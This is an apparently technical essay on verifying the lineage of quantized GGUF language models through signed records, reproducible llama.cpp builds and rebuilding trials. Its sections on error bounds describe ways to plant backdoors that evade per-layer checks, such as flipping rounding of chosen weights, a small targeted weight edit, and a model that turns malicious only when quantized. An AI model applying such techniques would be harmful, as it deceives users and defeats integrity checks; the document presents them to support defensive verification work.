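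This is close to the normal situation. Liu and Tsai note that whoever quantizes a GGUF model usually also supplies the 16-bit conversion, the importance matrix and the metadata. The quantizer's signature on the 16-bit file doesn't link that file to the signed parent. The chain needs either a second lineage record for the conversion or one record that covers both steps, like the one in the table. The intermediate hash is still worth including, because someone who rebuilds the model and gets a different final result can use it to find which step diverged.

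### The IETF draft

*Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle* (Sharif, 2026) is the most detailed proposal written specifically for models. It is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Anyone can submit such a draft, and this one has no official standing. The first version dates from March 2026, and Liu and Tsai cite a second from 26 August.

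Sharif's March version describes a chain of signed records that runs from the training data through the weights, quantization and deployment to each model output. Every record contains the hash of the one before it. The quantization record gives the parent's name, weight hash and signature, the quantization method, the hash of the quantized file, and the name and hash of the quantization tool. It also lists each layer's hash before and after quantization.

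This covers about half of the worked record above. It has no entry for the importance matrix, the number format of each tensor, the tokenizer, the chat template or the compiler settings. Liu and Tsai find that neither the draft nor the other specifications they examined require the importance matrix as an input to quantization. They add that a hash of the tool identifies the program that ran, but doesn't help someone with a different kind of computer build an equivalent program.

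The draft also fits poorly with the signatures that publishers already make. OMS hashes files, while Sharif's draft hashes weight tensors, either joined in a canonical order or layer by layer. The same model therefore has different hashes under the two schemes, so a publisher who has signed with OMS would have to sign again in the draft's format. One benefit of hashing tensors is that the hash can stay the same when the file format changes, as long as the tensors and their order are unchanged.

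Sharif's instructions for checking the full chain also omit a step. A deployment record may refer to a quantization record, but the instructions go directly from the deployment record to the weight record and then to the training data. Anyone implementing them for a quantized model would have to add a check of the quantization record.

### Why error bounds don't show that a change is benign

For each layer, the draft's quantization record contains two measures of how far the weights have moved:

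$$E_{\max} = \max_i |\hat{w}_i - w_i| \qquad \text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat{w}_i - w_i)^2$$

Here $w_i$ is a weight in the parent and $\hat{w}_i$ is its approximate value in the quantized file. Sharif wants verifiers to reject files whose errors exceed a threshold for the method, because unusually large errors in one layer may indicate tampering. The draft leaves the thresholds to implementers.

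Sharif's sample record has a maximum error of 0.0012 and a mean squared error of 0.00003. These values can't both be right, because the mean squared error can't exceed the square of the maximum error, which is 0.00000144. The values are only placeholders, but a verifier could reject a record with this inconsistency without downloading any weights.

The bounds improve on exact comparison by tolerating small, legitimate differences between machines. Anyone with both models can recompute the errors without knowing which compiler the quantizer used. But a user who has only the GGUF file has to trust the quantizer's figures.

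The more serious limitation is that a small change isn't necessarily a harmless one. Suppose neighbouring values in a 4-bit format are a distance $s$ apart. An honest quantizer who rounds each weight to the nearest value makes an error of at most $s/2$, and if the errors are evenly spread, the mean squared error is $s^2/12$. An attacker could take the 1% of weights that lie closest to the midpoint between two values and round them the other way. For a weight with an honest error of $e$, the squared error changes by

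$$(s-|e|)^2 - e^2 = s^2 - 2s|e|$$

For these weights the increase averages $0.005s^2$. The layer's mean squared error rises by about 0.06%, and its maximum error by at most 1%. In a model with eight billion parameters, the attacker chooses the rounding of 80 million weights. Real formats have different step sizes within one layer, so the attacker can add more error to some weights without raising the layer's maximum error. Liu and Tsai cite published attacks that plant backdoors by flipping the rounding direction of selected weights.

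Liu and Tsai also tried a targeted edit on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model. They altered the row of weights that determines how likely the model is to produce a particular next word, changing no weight by more than a tenth of the standard deviation of the weights in that tensor. The altered model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot". A second prompt also gave the chosen wrong answer, but a third, "two plus two equals", did not. The edits passed all three of Liu and Tsai's size-based tests, and the two researchers consider the draft's per-layer tolerances the same kind of check.

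An attacker can also prepare a malicious parent model and leave the quantization alone. In the Mind the Gap attack, which Liu and Tsai discuss, the model behaves well at full precision and misbehaves only after someone quantizes it honestly. The rounding errors are ordinary, so error bounds offer little protection. Sharif's first quantization threat, a model that appears benign at full precision and turns malicious when quantized, fits this attack.

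### Bills of materials and C2PA manifests

A bill of materials lists a product's parts, which for software are mostly libraries. CycloneDX has a version for machine learning, the ML-BOM, and SPDX is an international standard for the same purpose. Sharif objects that both describe a model's lineage as metadata without cryptographic verification. This is a fair objection to a plain file. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* notes that files in SPDX version 2.3 are unsigned, so an attacker can change even the checksums in them.

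A producer can easily meet this objection by putting the bill of materials in an in-toto statement and signing the statement. Missing information is a bigger problem. Liu and Tsai found that the ML-BOM doesn't require the importance matrix or the build environment, so a signed ML-BOM can meet all its own requirements and still lack details needed to rebuild the derivative.

C2PA is a standard for recording the origin and edits of photographs and video, and its guidance extends the method to AI models. A signed C2PA manifest lists a file's "ingredients", each with an address and a hash. A fine-tuned model or LoRA adapter has two ingredients, the base model and the fine-tuning dataset. Developers can also record each training checkpoint with the previous checkpoint as an ingredient, which lets users trace later releases back to a shared ancestor. The manifest goes in a separate file because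 model files can't embed one as images can.

C2PA gives no specific advice on quantization. Its closest guidance covers compressed datasets, where the unpacked file lists the compressed file as an ingredient. C2PA says users can verify that one came from the other if the compression is lossless, because unpacking the file again should give the same bytes. Quantization discards information, and repeating it may give different bytes unless the record also specifies the recipe and the environment. Someone quantizing a model could list the parent and the importance matrix as ingredients today, but would have to devise entries for the rest of the recipe and the environment.

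### Base-model tags and GGUF source fields

Most users currently learn about a model's parentage from unsigned declarations. On Hugging Face, an uploader can name a base model in the model card's metadata and state how the new model relates to it. Since May, users have been able to filter searches by these relations, either hiding every fine-tune, adapter, merge and quantization or listing just one of these types (Hugging Face, 2026). However, the metadata identifies the base model by repository name instead of by hash, and uploaders can enter any name.

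In June, Hugging Face also began authenticating uploads from automated workflows by the workflow's identity, so they don't need a stored password or token that could be stolen. Users still can't tell from this which inputs the workflow used.

GGUF files have optional fields for the parent's name and web address, which anyone can edit. If the quantizer signs the finished file, the signature also covers these fields, so the file carries a weak lineage record in the form of a signed claim about the parent's name. It can't become a full record because a file can't practically contain its own hash. Liu and Tsai add that GGUF has no standard field for the quantization tool's version or the build environment. The field general.quantization_version gives the revision of the quantization format, not the tool's version.

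Few publishers seem to provide more than this. In August 2026 Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face, of which 198 contained usable model files. None listed the compiler, processor architecture or floating-point settings used for quantization in the file's metadata or the model card, and only 19 cards included the llama.cpp release. The closest thing they describe to a working system is ggufpacker, an open-source project that packages a quantization's inputs and publishes attestations that other machines have reproduced its files exactly.

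Future releases of the main signing library may support signed provenance attestations. The Coalition for Secure AI described this as an aim in September 2025, and OpenSSF also leaves richer metadata, such as training data sources, for later work.

### What a valid record proves

The person with the backdoored GGUF file can write a lineage record in which every hash belongs to a real file. If the user's policy accepts this person as a quantizer, all six steps succeed. The record's only false claim is that the listed inputs produced the listed output, and none of the steps tests that claim.

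SLSA deals with this by having the user trust whoever builder.id identifies to run the build correctly and record it accurately. If an independent build service runs the quantization and signs the record, a dishonest uploader has to compromise or deceive that service. SLSA's Build Level 3 also requires the external parameters to be complete, so the uploader has no other way to influence the result. But when people quantize models on their own computers, the builder is also the person making the claim, so builder.id adds no assurance.

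A valid record proves that a named party made a particular claim about particular files. The claim may be false, but a complete record gives others enough detail to test it.

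## Quantizing a model so that others get the same bytes

Other people can test a lineage record by repeating the transformation, but only if repeating it faithfully gives the same bytes. The person who quantizes a model to GGUF can prevent most differences in the output between computers, compilers and releases of the tool by using one compiler setting and uploading a few extra files.

### From checkpoint to quantized file

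A checkpoint (the set of safetensors files that a developer releases) usually becomes a quantized GGUF file in two steps. First, a Python script from llama.cpp, convert-hf-to-gguf.py, rewrites it as a high-precision GGUF file, most often with 16 bits per weight. Then llama-quantize reads that file and writes a smaller one. Between the two steps, many people run llama-imatrix to compute an importance matrix. The tool's documentation, llama.cpp's *quantize*, recommends using a suitable matrix to limit the loss of accuracy.

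Even the first step involves choices. The guide from Qwen, Alibaba's model developer, gives one command that writes a float16 file and another that writes bfloat16, which keeps more information because Qwen3 models are trained in bfloat16. Two people who choose different formats start the second step with different weights wherever a value doesn't fit in float16. The script can also write an 8-bit file directly, as in an example from IBM, which leaves no 16-bit file to publish.

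The conversion also depends on other software. For most of its recent Granite models, IBM lists versions of llama.cpp and of Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, that have worked in its pipeline. For Granite 4.2, these are llama.cpp b9850 and Transformers 5.8.0. With some vision models, Transformers 4.52.1 and later put the wrong architecture name in config.json, so IBM's workflow corrects the name before converting the model, and anyone repeating the conversion would need to know about this. IBM provides more information than most quantizers do, but its list doesn't always show which versions produced a particular file. For granite-guardian-3.3-8b, it gives two versions of each program.

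Liu and Tsai write the quantization step as a function:

$$Q = T(W, \theta, C, M; E)$$

$Q$ is the quantized file, $W$ the high-precision weights, $\theta$ the recipe and $C$ the importance matrix. $M$ is the tokenizer, chat template and other metadata, and $E$ is the build environment. Others can check $Q$ by comparing hashes if the published information leaves only one possible output. In llama.cpp, $E$ affects the output because of how the program chooses scale factors, even though in ordinary mathematics the result of rounding a number doesn't depend on who does it.

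### Blocks, codes and scales

The k-quants, a widely used family of GGUF formats, divide a tensor into superblocks of 256 weights. In Q4_K, the main format in a Q4_K_M file, each superblock consists of eight blocks of 32 weights. Every weight has a 4-bit code $q_i$ between 0 and 15, and two codes share a byte. Each block also has a scale $s$ and an offset $m$, which convert the codes back into approximate weights:

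$$\hat{w}_i = s q_i - m$$

The codes take 128 bytes per superblock. The scales and offsets take another 16, because the format compresses them to 6 bits each and adds two 16-bit factors for the whole superblock. That makes 144 bytes for 256 weights, or 4.5 bits per weight.

If one code changes by 1, one weight moves by a full step of size $s$. A small change in a block's scale moves nearly all the weights in the block, each by a fraction of a step.

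The simplest way to choose $s$ would be to divide the range of the block's weights by 15. This gives poor results when one unusually large weight stretches the range, because the steps then become too coarse for the other 31. llama.cpp instead tries a series of candidate scales. For each one it rounds the weights to codes and adds up the squared errors:

$$\text{error} = \sum_{i=1}^{32} a_i (w_i - \hat{w}_i)^2$$

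It keeps the candidate with the smallest total. The factors $a_i$ determine how much each weight counts. With an importance matrix, a weight counts for more if it usually multiplies large inputs. Without one, the factors depend only on the sizes of the weights.

For Q8_0, an 8-bit format, the program calculates the scale for each block of 32 weights by dividing the block's largest absolute value by 127, without any such search.

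### How one rounding can change a stored code

Computers store floating-point numbers with limited precision, about seven decimal digits for a 32-bit float. To compute $a \times b + c$, a computer can round the product, add $c$ and round again. Many processors also have a fused multiply-add instruction, which does the whole calculation and rounds only once. A compiler can replace a separate multiplication and addition with this instruction, which is called floating-point contraction. This usually makes the program faster and slightly more accurate, but it changes the last digit of some results.

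Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and computes 3.6 × 3.6 + 5.76, which is exactly 18.72. If it rounds after each operation, the product 12.96 becomes 13.0, and the sum 18.76 becomes 18.8. A fused multiply-add rounds only once, at the end, so the result is 18.7.

Now let this sum be the total error for a candidate scale. To keep the example small, the block has only two weights, 87.8 and 11.8, which count equally, and the offset is zero. The program tries the scale 8.2 and then 8.5:

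| Candidate scale | Codes | Errors | Total with separate operations | Total with fused multiply-add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8.2 | 11 and 1 | −2.4 and 3.6 | 18.8 | 18.7 |
| 8.5 | 10 and 1 | 2.8 and 3.3 | 18.7 | 18.7 |

With separate operations, 8.5 has the smaller error, and the program stores the codes 10 and 1. With the fused instruction, the candidates tie, so the program keeps the one it tried first and stores 11 and 1. The exact totals are 18.72 and 18.73, so either choice is fine for the model's quality, but the two files have different hashes.

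Such close results are rare with seven digits instead of three, but there are many chances for them to occur in a model. The 1.5-billion-parameter model in Liu and Tsai's main experiment has about 1.1 billion weights in Q4_K format, or about 34 million blocks, and the program searches for a scale for each block. A different choice in just one block changes the file's hash.

### Four formats on two machines

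Liu and Tsai compared an Apple M4 computer (arm64), using the clang compiler, with an x86-64 Linux computer, using gcc. On each, they built llama.cpp release b10448 once with the default options and once with -ffp-contract=off, which forbids contraction. They then used all four builds to quantize the same 16-bit file of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, without an importance matrix.

They tested four formats: Q4_K_M, Q5_K_M and IQ4_XS, which all use a scale search, and Q8_0. That made 16 configurations, and they ran each one ten times. In all 16, the ten runs gave identical files. Between the two machines the results were:

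| Format | Default builds | Contraction off |
|---|---|---|
| Q4_K_M | Different | Identical |
| Q5_K_M | Different | Identical |
| IQ4_XS | Different | Identical |
| Q8_0 | Identical | Identical |

The default builds produced different files for three of the four formats, and turning off contraction with one compiler flag removed every difference. The arm64 instruction set includes fused multiply-add, and clang uses it by default. The basic x86-64 instruction set, for which release b10448 compiles its quantization code, lacks it, so the default x86-64 build did no contraction and its output already matched the files made with contraction off. The flag therefore changed only the Apple machine's output.

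However, x86-64 builds are not always safe. Older releases such as b3772 compile the quantization code with -march=native, which lets the compiler use every instruction the build machine supports, including fused multiply-add on most recent x86-64 processors. *Avoid -march=native when reproducible build is wanted* (bmwiedemann, 2025) changed llama.cpp's build files to drop this option on request, because compiling on different machines produced different programs. Liu and Tsai also tried b3772 on both machines. The default builds again produced different output, while the builds without contraction produced identical tensor data, with or without an importance matrix.

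The builds with and without contraction produced Q4_K_M files that differed in 0.22% of their weights and Q5_K_M files that differed in 0.056%. In the Q4_K_M file, the median change was 1.4% of the standard deviation of the weights in the same tensor. The metadata was identical. About one scale byte in 830 differed, compared with one code byte in 2,900, as one would expect if the differences start in the search for scales. Code bytes still made up 73% of the differing bytes, because a file contains far more of them.

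Rebuilders who want the same bytes need either the quantizer's environment or a setting that produces the same output in any environment. Projects that make software builds reproducible can often remove differences instead, because many come from timestamps or folder names, which a build can omit or standardize without affecting the program. In a quantized model the differences are in the weights, so they can't be removed this way.

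Turning contraction off has no clear effect on quality. Liu and Tsai measured perplexity, which shows how poorly a model predicts the next piece of a text, on the wikitext-2 collection. The Q4_K_M file scored 10.750 with contraction off and 10.744 with the default build. The standard error of the difference was 0.005, so a gap of 0.006 could easily be chance. They tested only one model and one format, but I would be surprised by a large effect elsewhere, since the two builds disagree mainly where two scales fit almost equally well.

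The fraction of differing bytes grew with model size in Q4_K_M files of Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. For the two larger models, Liu and Tsai compared the default and contraction-off builds on the Apple machine, not the two machines with each other. At 1.5 billion parameters, both comparisons give exactly the same differences. Three models from one family are too few to predict the fraction for other models, but anyone quantizing a large model shouldn't rely on two default builds to produce the same bytes.

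### Why quantizers should publish the importance matrix

To make an importance matrix, llama-imatrix runs the model on a sample text and, for each input to a tensor, adds up the squares of the values that pass through. Because computers round, the order of the additions affects the total. On the three-digit computer, 100 + 0.4 is 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Different processors add numbers in differently sized groups, and every layer of the model contains such sums, so small differences between processors build up from layer to layer.

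Liu and Tsai tried to recompute the published matrix for a quantized version of Qwen3.5-0.8B, using the publisher's 16-bit file, the sample text linked from the model card, and the llama.cpp release that the card names. Their matrix had the same 186 entries as the published one, each computed from the same number of tokens, but the importance values in every entry were slightly different. The median difference was about 0.0055% on both the arm64 and the x86-64 machine, and the two machines' matrices differed from each other by 0.0022%. Turning contraction off did not change the arm64 result. Liu and Tsai conclude that the publisher presumably computed the matrix in a way they didn't test. A graphics processor (GPU) is an obvious candidate, but that is a guess.

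These small differences changed the quantized file. When Liu and Tsai quantized the model with their own matrix, 141 of the 335 tensors differed from the published file, although the same settings had reproduced that file exactly with the publisher's matrix. The matrix has entries for only 186 tensors, so the change affected about three quarters of the tensors it could have. The matrix values feed into the factors $a_i$ in the error formula, so a tiny change can decide a close comparison between two scales.

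A quantizer therefore has to publish the importance matrix itself and record its hash, because naming the sample text and the release isn't enough. The file is typically only a few megabytes for an eight-billion-parameter model.

The hash shows which matrix the quantizer used, but not whether its values were really computed from the sample text. Someone could fill a matrix with numbers chosen to push the rounding in a particular direction, and anyone who rebuilt the model with that matrix would get the same file. Recomputing the matrix from the sample text would expose large changes, since the values should agree to within a small fraction of a percent. Changes smaller than the normal variation between machines would go undetected, and even that variation is enough to change many tensors.

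### A procedure for producers

A quantizer who wants other people to get the same GGUF file can work like this:

1. Note the parent's commit, convert the model with known versions of llama.cpp and Transformers, and publish the 16-bit file and its hash.
2. Compute the importance matrix once, publish it, and use that exact file for every quantized version.
3. Choose a release of llama.cpp and compile llama-quantize with -ffp-contract=off.
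4. Write down the format of every tensor and pass these formats to the tool explicitly.
5. Quantize the model, repeat the work on a machine with a different architecture, and compare the hashes.
6. Enter the release, commit, compiler, flags and architecture in the lineage record, and sign it.

Publishing the 16-bit file takes by far the most storage. A quantizer who can't store it should at least publish its hash, so that rebuilders can convert the parent themselves and check their result. They need the same release of the converter to do this. When Liu and Tsai repeated one publisher's conversion with the release the publisher had named, they got the same file, but a newer release produced the same weights with different metadata.

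The llama.cpp release matters for quantization too. When localLLM, an R package, moved from an April 2026 build of llama.cpp to an October one, the update included about 3,100 changes. Most of them were probably unrelated to quantization. But a draft contribution by compilade reworks the search for scales, and a change like that could alter the stored codes on every machine, whatever the compiler settings.

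The record should contain llama.cpp's version number, build number and commit, because many builds can share one of the version numbers, such as 0.1.0, that the project introduced in 2026. The web tool gguf-my-repo is a poor choice for reproducing the same bytes because it copies the latest llama.cpp source every six hours, so two people who use it on the same day may run different code. The name of a format does not identify the program that wrote the file, since Brevitas, AMD's quantization library, can also produce Q4_K files.

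The fourth step is necessary because a preset such as Q4_K_M leaves the format of each tensor to rules inside the program. In llama.cpp, *llama-quant.cpp* sorts tensors into broad categories to choose their formats. It also handles the --tensor-type option, which lets a quantizer set the format of particular tensors. The complete list of tensor formats has a few hundred short entries. The header of a finished GGUF file contains the same information, so a quantizer who didn't keep the list can recover it.

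Omitting the architecture is unsafe even with contraction turned off. Using release b9222, Liu and Tsai found Q8_0 files in which one tensor contained all-zero blocks. The scale of such a block is zero, so any code gives the right weight, and the arm64 and x86-64 versions of the program stored different codes. The files therefore had different hashes even though the models were numerically identical. The comparison in the fifth step would reveal such a problem before publication.

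The output includes the importance matrix's file path, which can vary between runs. The person quantizing the model can keep it constant by starting the program from the matrix's folder and giving only the file name. Rebuilders who do the same should get matching metadata as well as matching weights.

### ggufpacker and pull request 25353

ggufpacker, the open-source project that publishes attestations of exact reproductions, already automates much of this procedure and repeats the work on public build servers. Its developer, theadamdanielsson, also opened pull request 25353 in July 2026, a proposal to compile ggml-quants.c, the llama.cpp file with the scale search, with contraction off for everyone. Liu and Tsai credit these two projects with finding the differences between platforms, tracing them to contraction and fixing them. Their own experiments confirm the result independently.

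ggufpacker can do less for files that quantizers made before the fix. According to the project, it can reproduce older Q8_0 files exactly, but most older k-quants need a correction, a stored set of differences that turns the rebuilt file into the published one. ggufpacker doesn't issue attestations for these. That seems right, because a correction would restore the published bytes just as well if someone had tampered with them.

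Liu and Tsai describe the pull request as still open in September 2026 and urge the maintainers to merge it. The maintainers may have merged it since. Anyone who compiles llama.cpp can add the flag without waiting for the merge, and adding it does no harm if a later release already includes it. People who use precompiled programs need to find out how those programs were compiled.

The one drawback of merging the proposal is that a new default build on an arm64 machine would no longer reproduce files from an older default build on the same machine. Rebuilders would still need to know which release made a file to choose the right setting. I think the change is worth making anyway, because few people will ever compile the program with a special flag, and the new default would cover everyone else.

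### What remains untested

Liu and Tsai's main comparison covers two combinations of processor and compiler. They did not test Microsoft's compiler, which is used to build many Windows programs and has different options for floating-point arithmetic. They also did not test older formats such as Q4_0 with an importance matrix, which makes llama.cpp search for scales in those formats too.

llama.cpp quantizes on the CPU even when built for NVIDIA GPUs, so a GPU build should produce the same GGUF file as a CPU build, although Liu and Tsai did not confirm this. However, people who quantize models often compute an importance matrix on a GPU, where the order of additions may vary in ways that Liu and Tsai's CPU tests could not show.

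The largest gap concerns GPTQ and AWQ, two popular quantization methods outside llama.cpp that normally run on GPUs. GPTQ rounds the columns of a weight matrix one after another and adjusts the remaining columns to compensate for each error. If one weight rounds differently, the weights after it in the same row can change too. AWQ uses sample text to find the parts of a matrix that matter most and rescales them before rounding, so small differences in that calculation can change the stored weights. Recording the GPU model and all software versions may be enough to reproduce such a file, but Liu and Tsai did not try it, and they warn that these methods may have no single correct output. In that case, they suggest using a processor with a protected area that signs a statement of which program ran on which inputs. Users would then have to trust the processor's manufacturer, because they could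 not repeat the work.

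## Checking a published quantized model by rebuilding it

A rebuilder repeats the transformation that a quantizer claims to have carried out and compares the result with the published file. If the two are identical, the file is a faithful derivative, and nobody has to take the quantizer's word for it. The method comes from free software, where it is called reproducible builds. Debian, a Linux distribution, has applied it to tens of thousands of packages.

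### How Debian rebuilds its packages

Anyone can read the source code of free software, but most people install a version that somebody else compiled and can't tell whether it really came from that source. Levsen (2026), in *reproduce.debian.net*, calls a build reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can recreate the specified files bit for bit. A 4-bit model relates to its signed parent much as a compiled program relates to its source code.

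Debian has two services that test whether rebuilding a package produces identical bytes. The older one builds each package twice, deliberately changing the conditions between builds to find anything that could make the output vary. In the bookworm release, 96.9% of packages passed. The newer one, reproduce.debian.net, checks the packages that Debian distributes. It recreates the environment that Debian's build machine recorded in each package's .buildinfo file, rebuilds the package and compares the result byte for byte with the distributed version. In May 2026 it could reproduce 95.6% of the x86-64 packages in trixie, the current stable release, and 97.2% of those in forky, the next one.

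Liu and Tsai compare quantized models with the first kind of figure. The second kind is a fairer comparison, because someone rebuilding a model also starts from a published file and tries to recreate the conditions in which somebody else made it.

Debian needed more than a decade to reach these rates. Levsen counts 4,347 fixed bugs related to reproducibility. In May, Gevers (2026) announced a stricter policy in *bits from the release team*. Debian now keeps a new package out of "testing", the branch that becomes the next release, if its rebuilders can't reproduce the package. The same applies to a package in testing that used to be reproducible and no longer is. Maintainers can ask for exceptions.

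Other collections of software have much lower rates. In a study of popular Python packages, Dietrich and colleagues found that only 15.4% of one tool's rebuilds and 19.1% of another's were identical to the published files (summarised in Reproducible Builds, July 2026). In Oreofe Solarin's study of container images, just over half of the software projects produced a working image, and only 2.7% of those images were identical when built again without special configuration (reported in Reproducible Builds, February 2026).

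Dietrich and colleagues ignored differences that don't matter and showed that many of the non-identical Python packages were still equivalent. Someone who rebuilds a quantized model can ignore differences in parts of the metadata in the same way, but two builds of llama.cpp may also produce different weights.

### The rebuilder's procedure

With a complete lineage record, a rebuilder can work through these steps:

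1. Verify the signatures on the record and the parent, download the parent and the importance matrix, and check their hashes.
2. Convert the parent to a 16-bit GGUF file with the recorded version of the converter, and compare its hash with the recorded one.
3. Compile the recorded release of llama.cpp with the recorded compiler settings, on the recorded type of processor.
4. Quantize the 16-bit file, using the importance matrix and the recorded format for each tensor.
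5. Compare the output with the published file.
6. Sign a statement of the result and add it to an append-only log.

The rebuilder should compile llama.cpp from source in the third step, even if a precompiled program is available. If an attacker has altered the precompiled program and the quantizer and rebuilder both download it, they will produce the same bad file and the comparison will succeed.

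The quickest test in the fifth step is to compare the hashes of the two whole files, but it can fail merely because the importance matrix had a different local path. Liu and Tsai therefore hashed each tensor's data separately and left out the metadata. Separate hashes also show which tensors differ, which helps find the cause.

Comparing only tensors would miss a malicious chat template, so the rebuilder also has to compare the tokenizer and the template with the parent's files. Taking the metadata from the quantizer's 16-bit file doesn't help, because a template changed there would reappear in the rebuilt model.

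Hardly any published GGUF file comes with a record like this, but a rebuilder can find some of the information elsewhere. The model card may give the llama.cpp release, the header of the published file lists every tensor's format, and some quantizers upload the importance matrix. The rebuilder usually has to guess the compiler and processor.

### A survey of 198 popular repositories

Liu and Tsai wanted to know how many widely used GGUF files come with enough information for a rebuild. Their August 2026 survey covered 198 repositories from 61 publishers, all among Hugging Face's 200 most downloaded over the previous 30 days. They chose one file from each repository, a Q4_K_M version if there was one, and downloaded only the beginning of it, because the header contains all the metadata.

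A file passed if an outsider could obtain the full-precision weights and any importance matrix, and find a record of the quantization tool's version and the build environment. Liu and Tsai's Independent Verifiability Rate is the share of files that pass.

| What an outsider could find | Repositories out of 198 |
|---|---|
| Full-precision weights and any importance matrix, counting weights in the declared parent's repository | 148 |
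| The same, counting only a full-precision GGUF file in the repository itself | 111 |
| The llama.cpp release, on the model card | 19 |
| The full build environment | 0 |
| Everything required | 0 |

The figure of 148 is probably too high because some publishers fine-tune a model before they quantize it, which makes the declared parent's weights the wrong starting point. The stricter rule avoids this error but also excludes quantizers who work directly from a public model and don't upload their 16-bit file, even though a rebuilder could repeat their conversion.

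Because GGUF has no standard fields for some of this, Liu and Tsai also searched the model cards. Of the 19 cards that give the llama.cpp release, 18 come from two publishers who use a standard template. Another 60 cards mention platforms such as Apple Silicon, but only for running the model. For 12 cards, Liu and Tsai also asked a language model to find build details that would prove their low score wrong. It found a few compiler flags on one card and nothing close to a full description on any.

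The result of 0 out of 198 measures disclosure, not whether the files can be reproduced. No file could have passed on its metadata alone. But a rebuilder without a record who guesses the release and the compiler, and gets exactly the published weights, has reproduced the model as surely as one who read those details in a signed document.

Liu and Tsai reproduced three of the 198 files, so a determined rebuilder could reproduce at least 1.5% of them. They attempted only four, so the real share could be far higher. The missing information matters more for some files than for others. Of the 198 files, 154 use a format for which llama.cpp searches for scales, so a different compiler can change the weights. For the other 44, which include many 8-bit files, Liu and Tsai haven't shown that a rebuilder needs to know the environment.

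### The rebuilding trial

The four files came from repositories by one quantizer, who publishes as bartowski. Each repository contains a full-precision GGUF file, the importance matrix, and Q4_K_M and Q8_0 versions, so Liu and Tsai could test eight files. The model cards give the llama.cpp release. Liu and Tsai also tested two files of an IBM Granite model from the same quantizer.

They first used only what the cards and repositories disclosed, with llama.cpp's stock preset for each format. Then they read the format of every tensor from the published file's header and passed this recipe to the tool. The table gives the number of tensors that came out identical to the published ones:

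| File | Tensors | x86-64, stock preset | x86-64, publisher's recipe | arm64, publisher's recipe, contraction off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B Q4_K_M | 335 | 260 | 335 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-2B Q4_K_M | 335 | 260 | 335 | 335 |
| Qwen3.5-4B Q4_K_M | 441 | 341 | 441 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Q4_K_M | 339 | 170 | same as stock | 141 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B Q8_0 | 335 | 299 | 335 | 334 |
| Qwen3.5-2B Q8_0 | 335 | 299 | 335 | 334 |
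| Qwen3.5-4B Q8_0 | 441 | 393 | 441 | 441 |
| Qwen2.5-7B Q8_0 | 339 | 339 | same as stock | 339 |
| Granite-4.2-3b Q4_K_M | 363 | 263 | 363 | not tested |
| Granite-4.2-3b Q8_0 | 363 | 363 | same as stock | not tested |

Rebuilding bartowski's Q4_K_M version of Qwen3.5-0.8B with the stock preset reproduced 260 of its 335 tensors. The other 75 didn't match because bartowski had stored them in different formats. Qwen3.5 is a hybrid model, in which some layers use a state-space design instead of ordinary attention. Bartowski keeps tensors from those layers as 32-bit floats and gives some others more bits than the preset does. The model card lists the format only as "Q4_K_M". When the model was rebuilt with bartowski's recipe, all 335 tensors matched.

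Bartowski offers this model in 23 quantized versions. Liu and Tsai reproduced none of them using only the format name, but reproduced all 23 when they used the recipe. They found a different undisclosed recipe for Granite, in which the quantizer gives the attention tensors extra bits.

On the Apple machine, the default build of llama.cpp added a second problem, floating-point contraction, which changed 142 of the 335 tensors in the smallest Q4_K_M file even with the right recipe. With the stock preset as well, 195 tensors failed to match. The preset alone accounted for 75 mismatches, so 22 tensors must have had both problems. A rebuilder who fixed only one problem would still have seen a mismatch, and might have wrongly concluded that the fix was irrelevant.

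With both the recipe and the compiler setting, seven of the eight Qwen files matched completely on x86-64 and five on arm64. Two of the three files that failed on arm64 were 8-bit files in which a single tensor differed because of the all-zero blocks described in the previous section.

The third failure, the Q4_K_M version of Qwen2.5-7B, occurred on both machines. The quantizer used b3772, the older release whose output can depend on the build machine's exact processor. Liu and Tsai tried six builds, and even the best reproduced only about half of the tensors. For a Q4_K_M file of Qwen2.5-1.5B from the same release, four honest rebuilds gave three different results, none of which matched the published file. The 8-bit version of the 7B model also came from that release, but it matched on both machines using only the information on the card.

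All these tests start from the quantizer's own full-precision GGUF file, which the developer's signature doesn't cover. Liu and Tsai tested the preceding step, from the developer's checkpoint to full-precision GGUF, only once, in the exact conversion mentioned in the previous section. That test started from Qwen's published checkpoint of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model whose 4-bit file they couldn't reproduce, so they have no example in which both steps gave the published bytes.

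This is one preprint, and the trial covers a single quantizer and two developers' models. Liu and Tsai describe the repositories as best cases because their publisher discloses more than most, so the score of seven out of eight is weak evidence about GGUF files in general. No replication or published criticism seems to have appeared yet. A replication would be fairly easy to attempt, because Liu and Tsai have released their repository list, scripts and raw data.

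### How to read a mismatch

kpcyrd, in *rebuilderd*, the documentation of the program behind reproduce.debian.net, warns that a failed rebuild is more likely to come from a build process that varies than from an attack. This applies at least as much to quantized models, given how little quantizers disclose.

How strongly a mismatch suggests tampering depends on how often legitimate files also fail to match. This example keeps the earlier assumption that one upload in a thousand is malicious, and adds that malicious files never match. If half of all legitimate files also fail because rebuilders have to guess the environment, a mismatch raises the probability of tampering only from 0.1% to 0.2%. If 3% of legitimate files fail, which is roughly Debian's rate, the probability rises to about 3%. If complete records from quantizers reduced that failure rate to one in ten thousand, the probability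 would rise to about 91%.

A match is much easier to interpret than a mismatch, because an altered file can't match by chance, however many compilers and releases the rebuilder tried. It shows that the stated inputs produce this file. It doesn't show that the parent model is safe, since a rebuild would copy any backdoor in the parent and still match.

After a mismatch, the pattern of differences usually suggests what to try next:

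| What differs | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Only the metadata | A local file path, another version of the converter, or a changed chat template | Compare the fields one by one |
| The formats of some tensors | A recipe other than the stock preset | Read the formats from the published file's header |
| Many tensors, in the same formats | Another compiler, processor, release or importance matrix | Check the matrix's hash, then try other builds |
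| One or two tensors, which decode to the same weights | All-zero blocks | Repeat the work on the other type of processor |
| One or two tensors, which decode to different weights | No harmless case in the trial | Ask the quantizer, and ask a second rebuilder to repeat the work |

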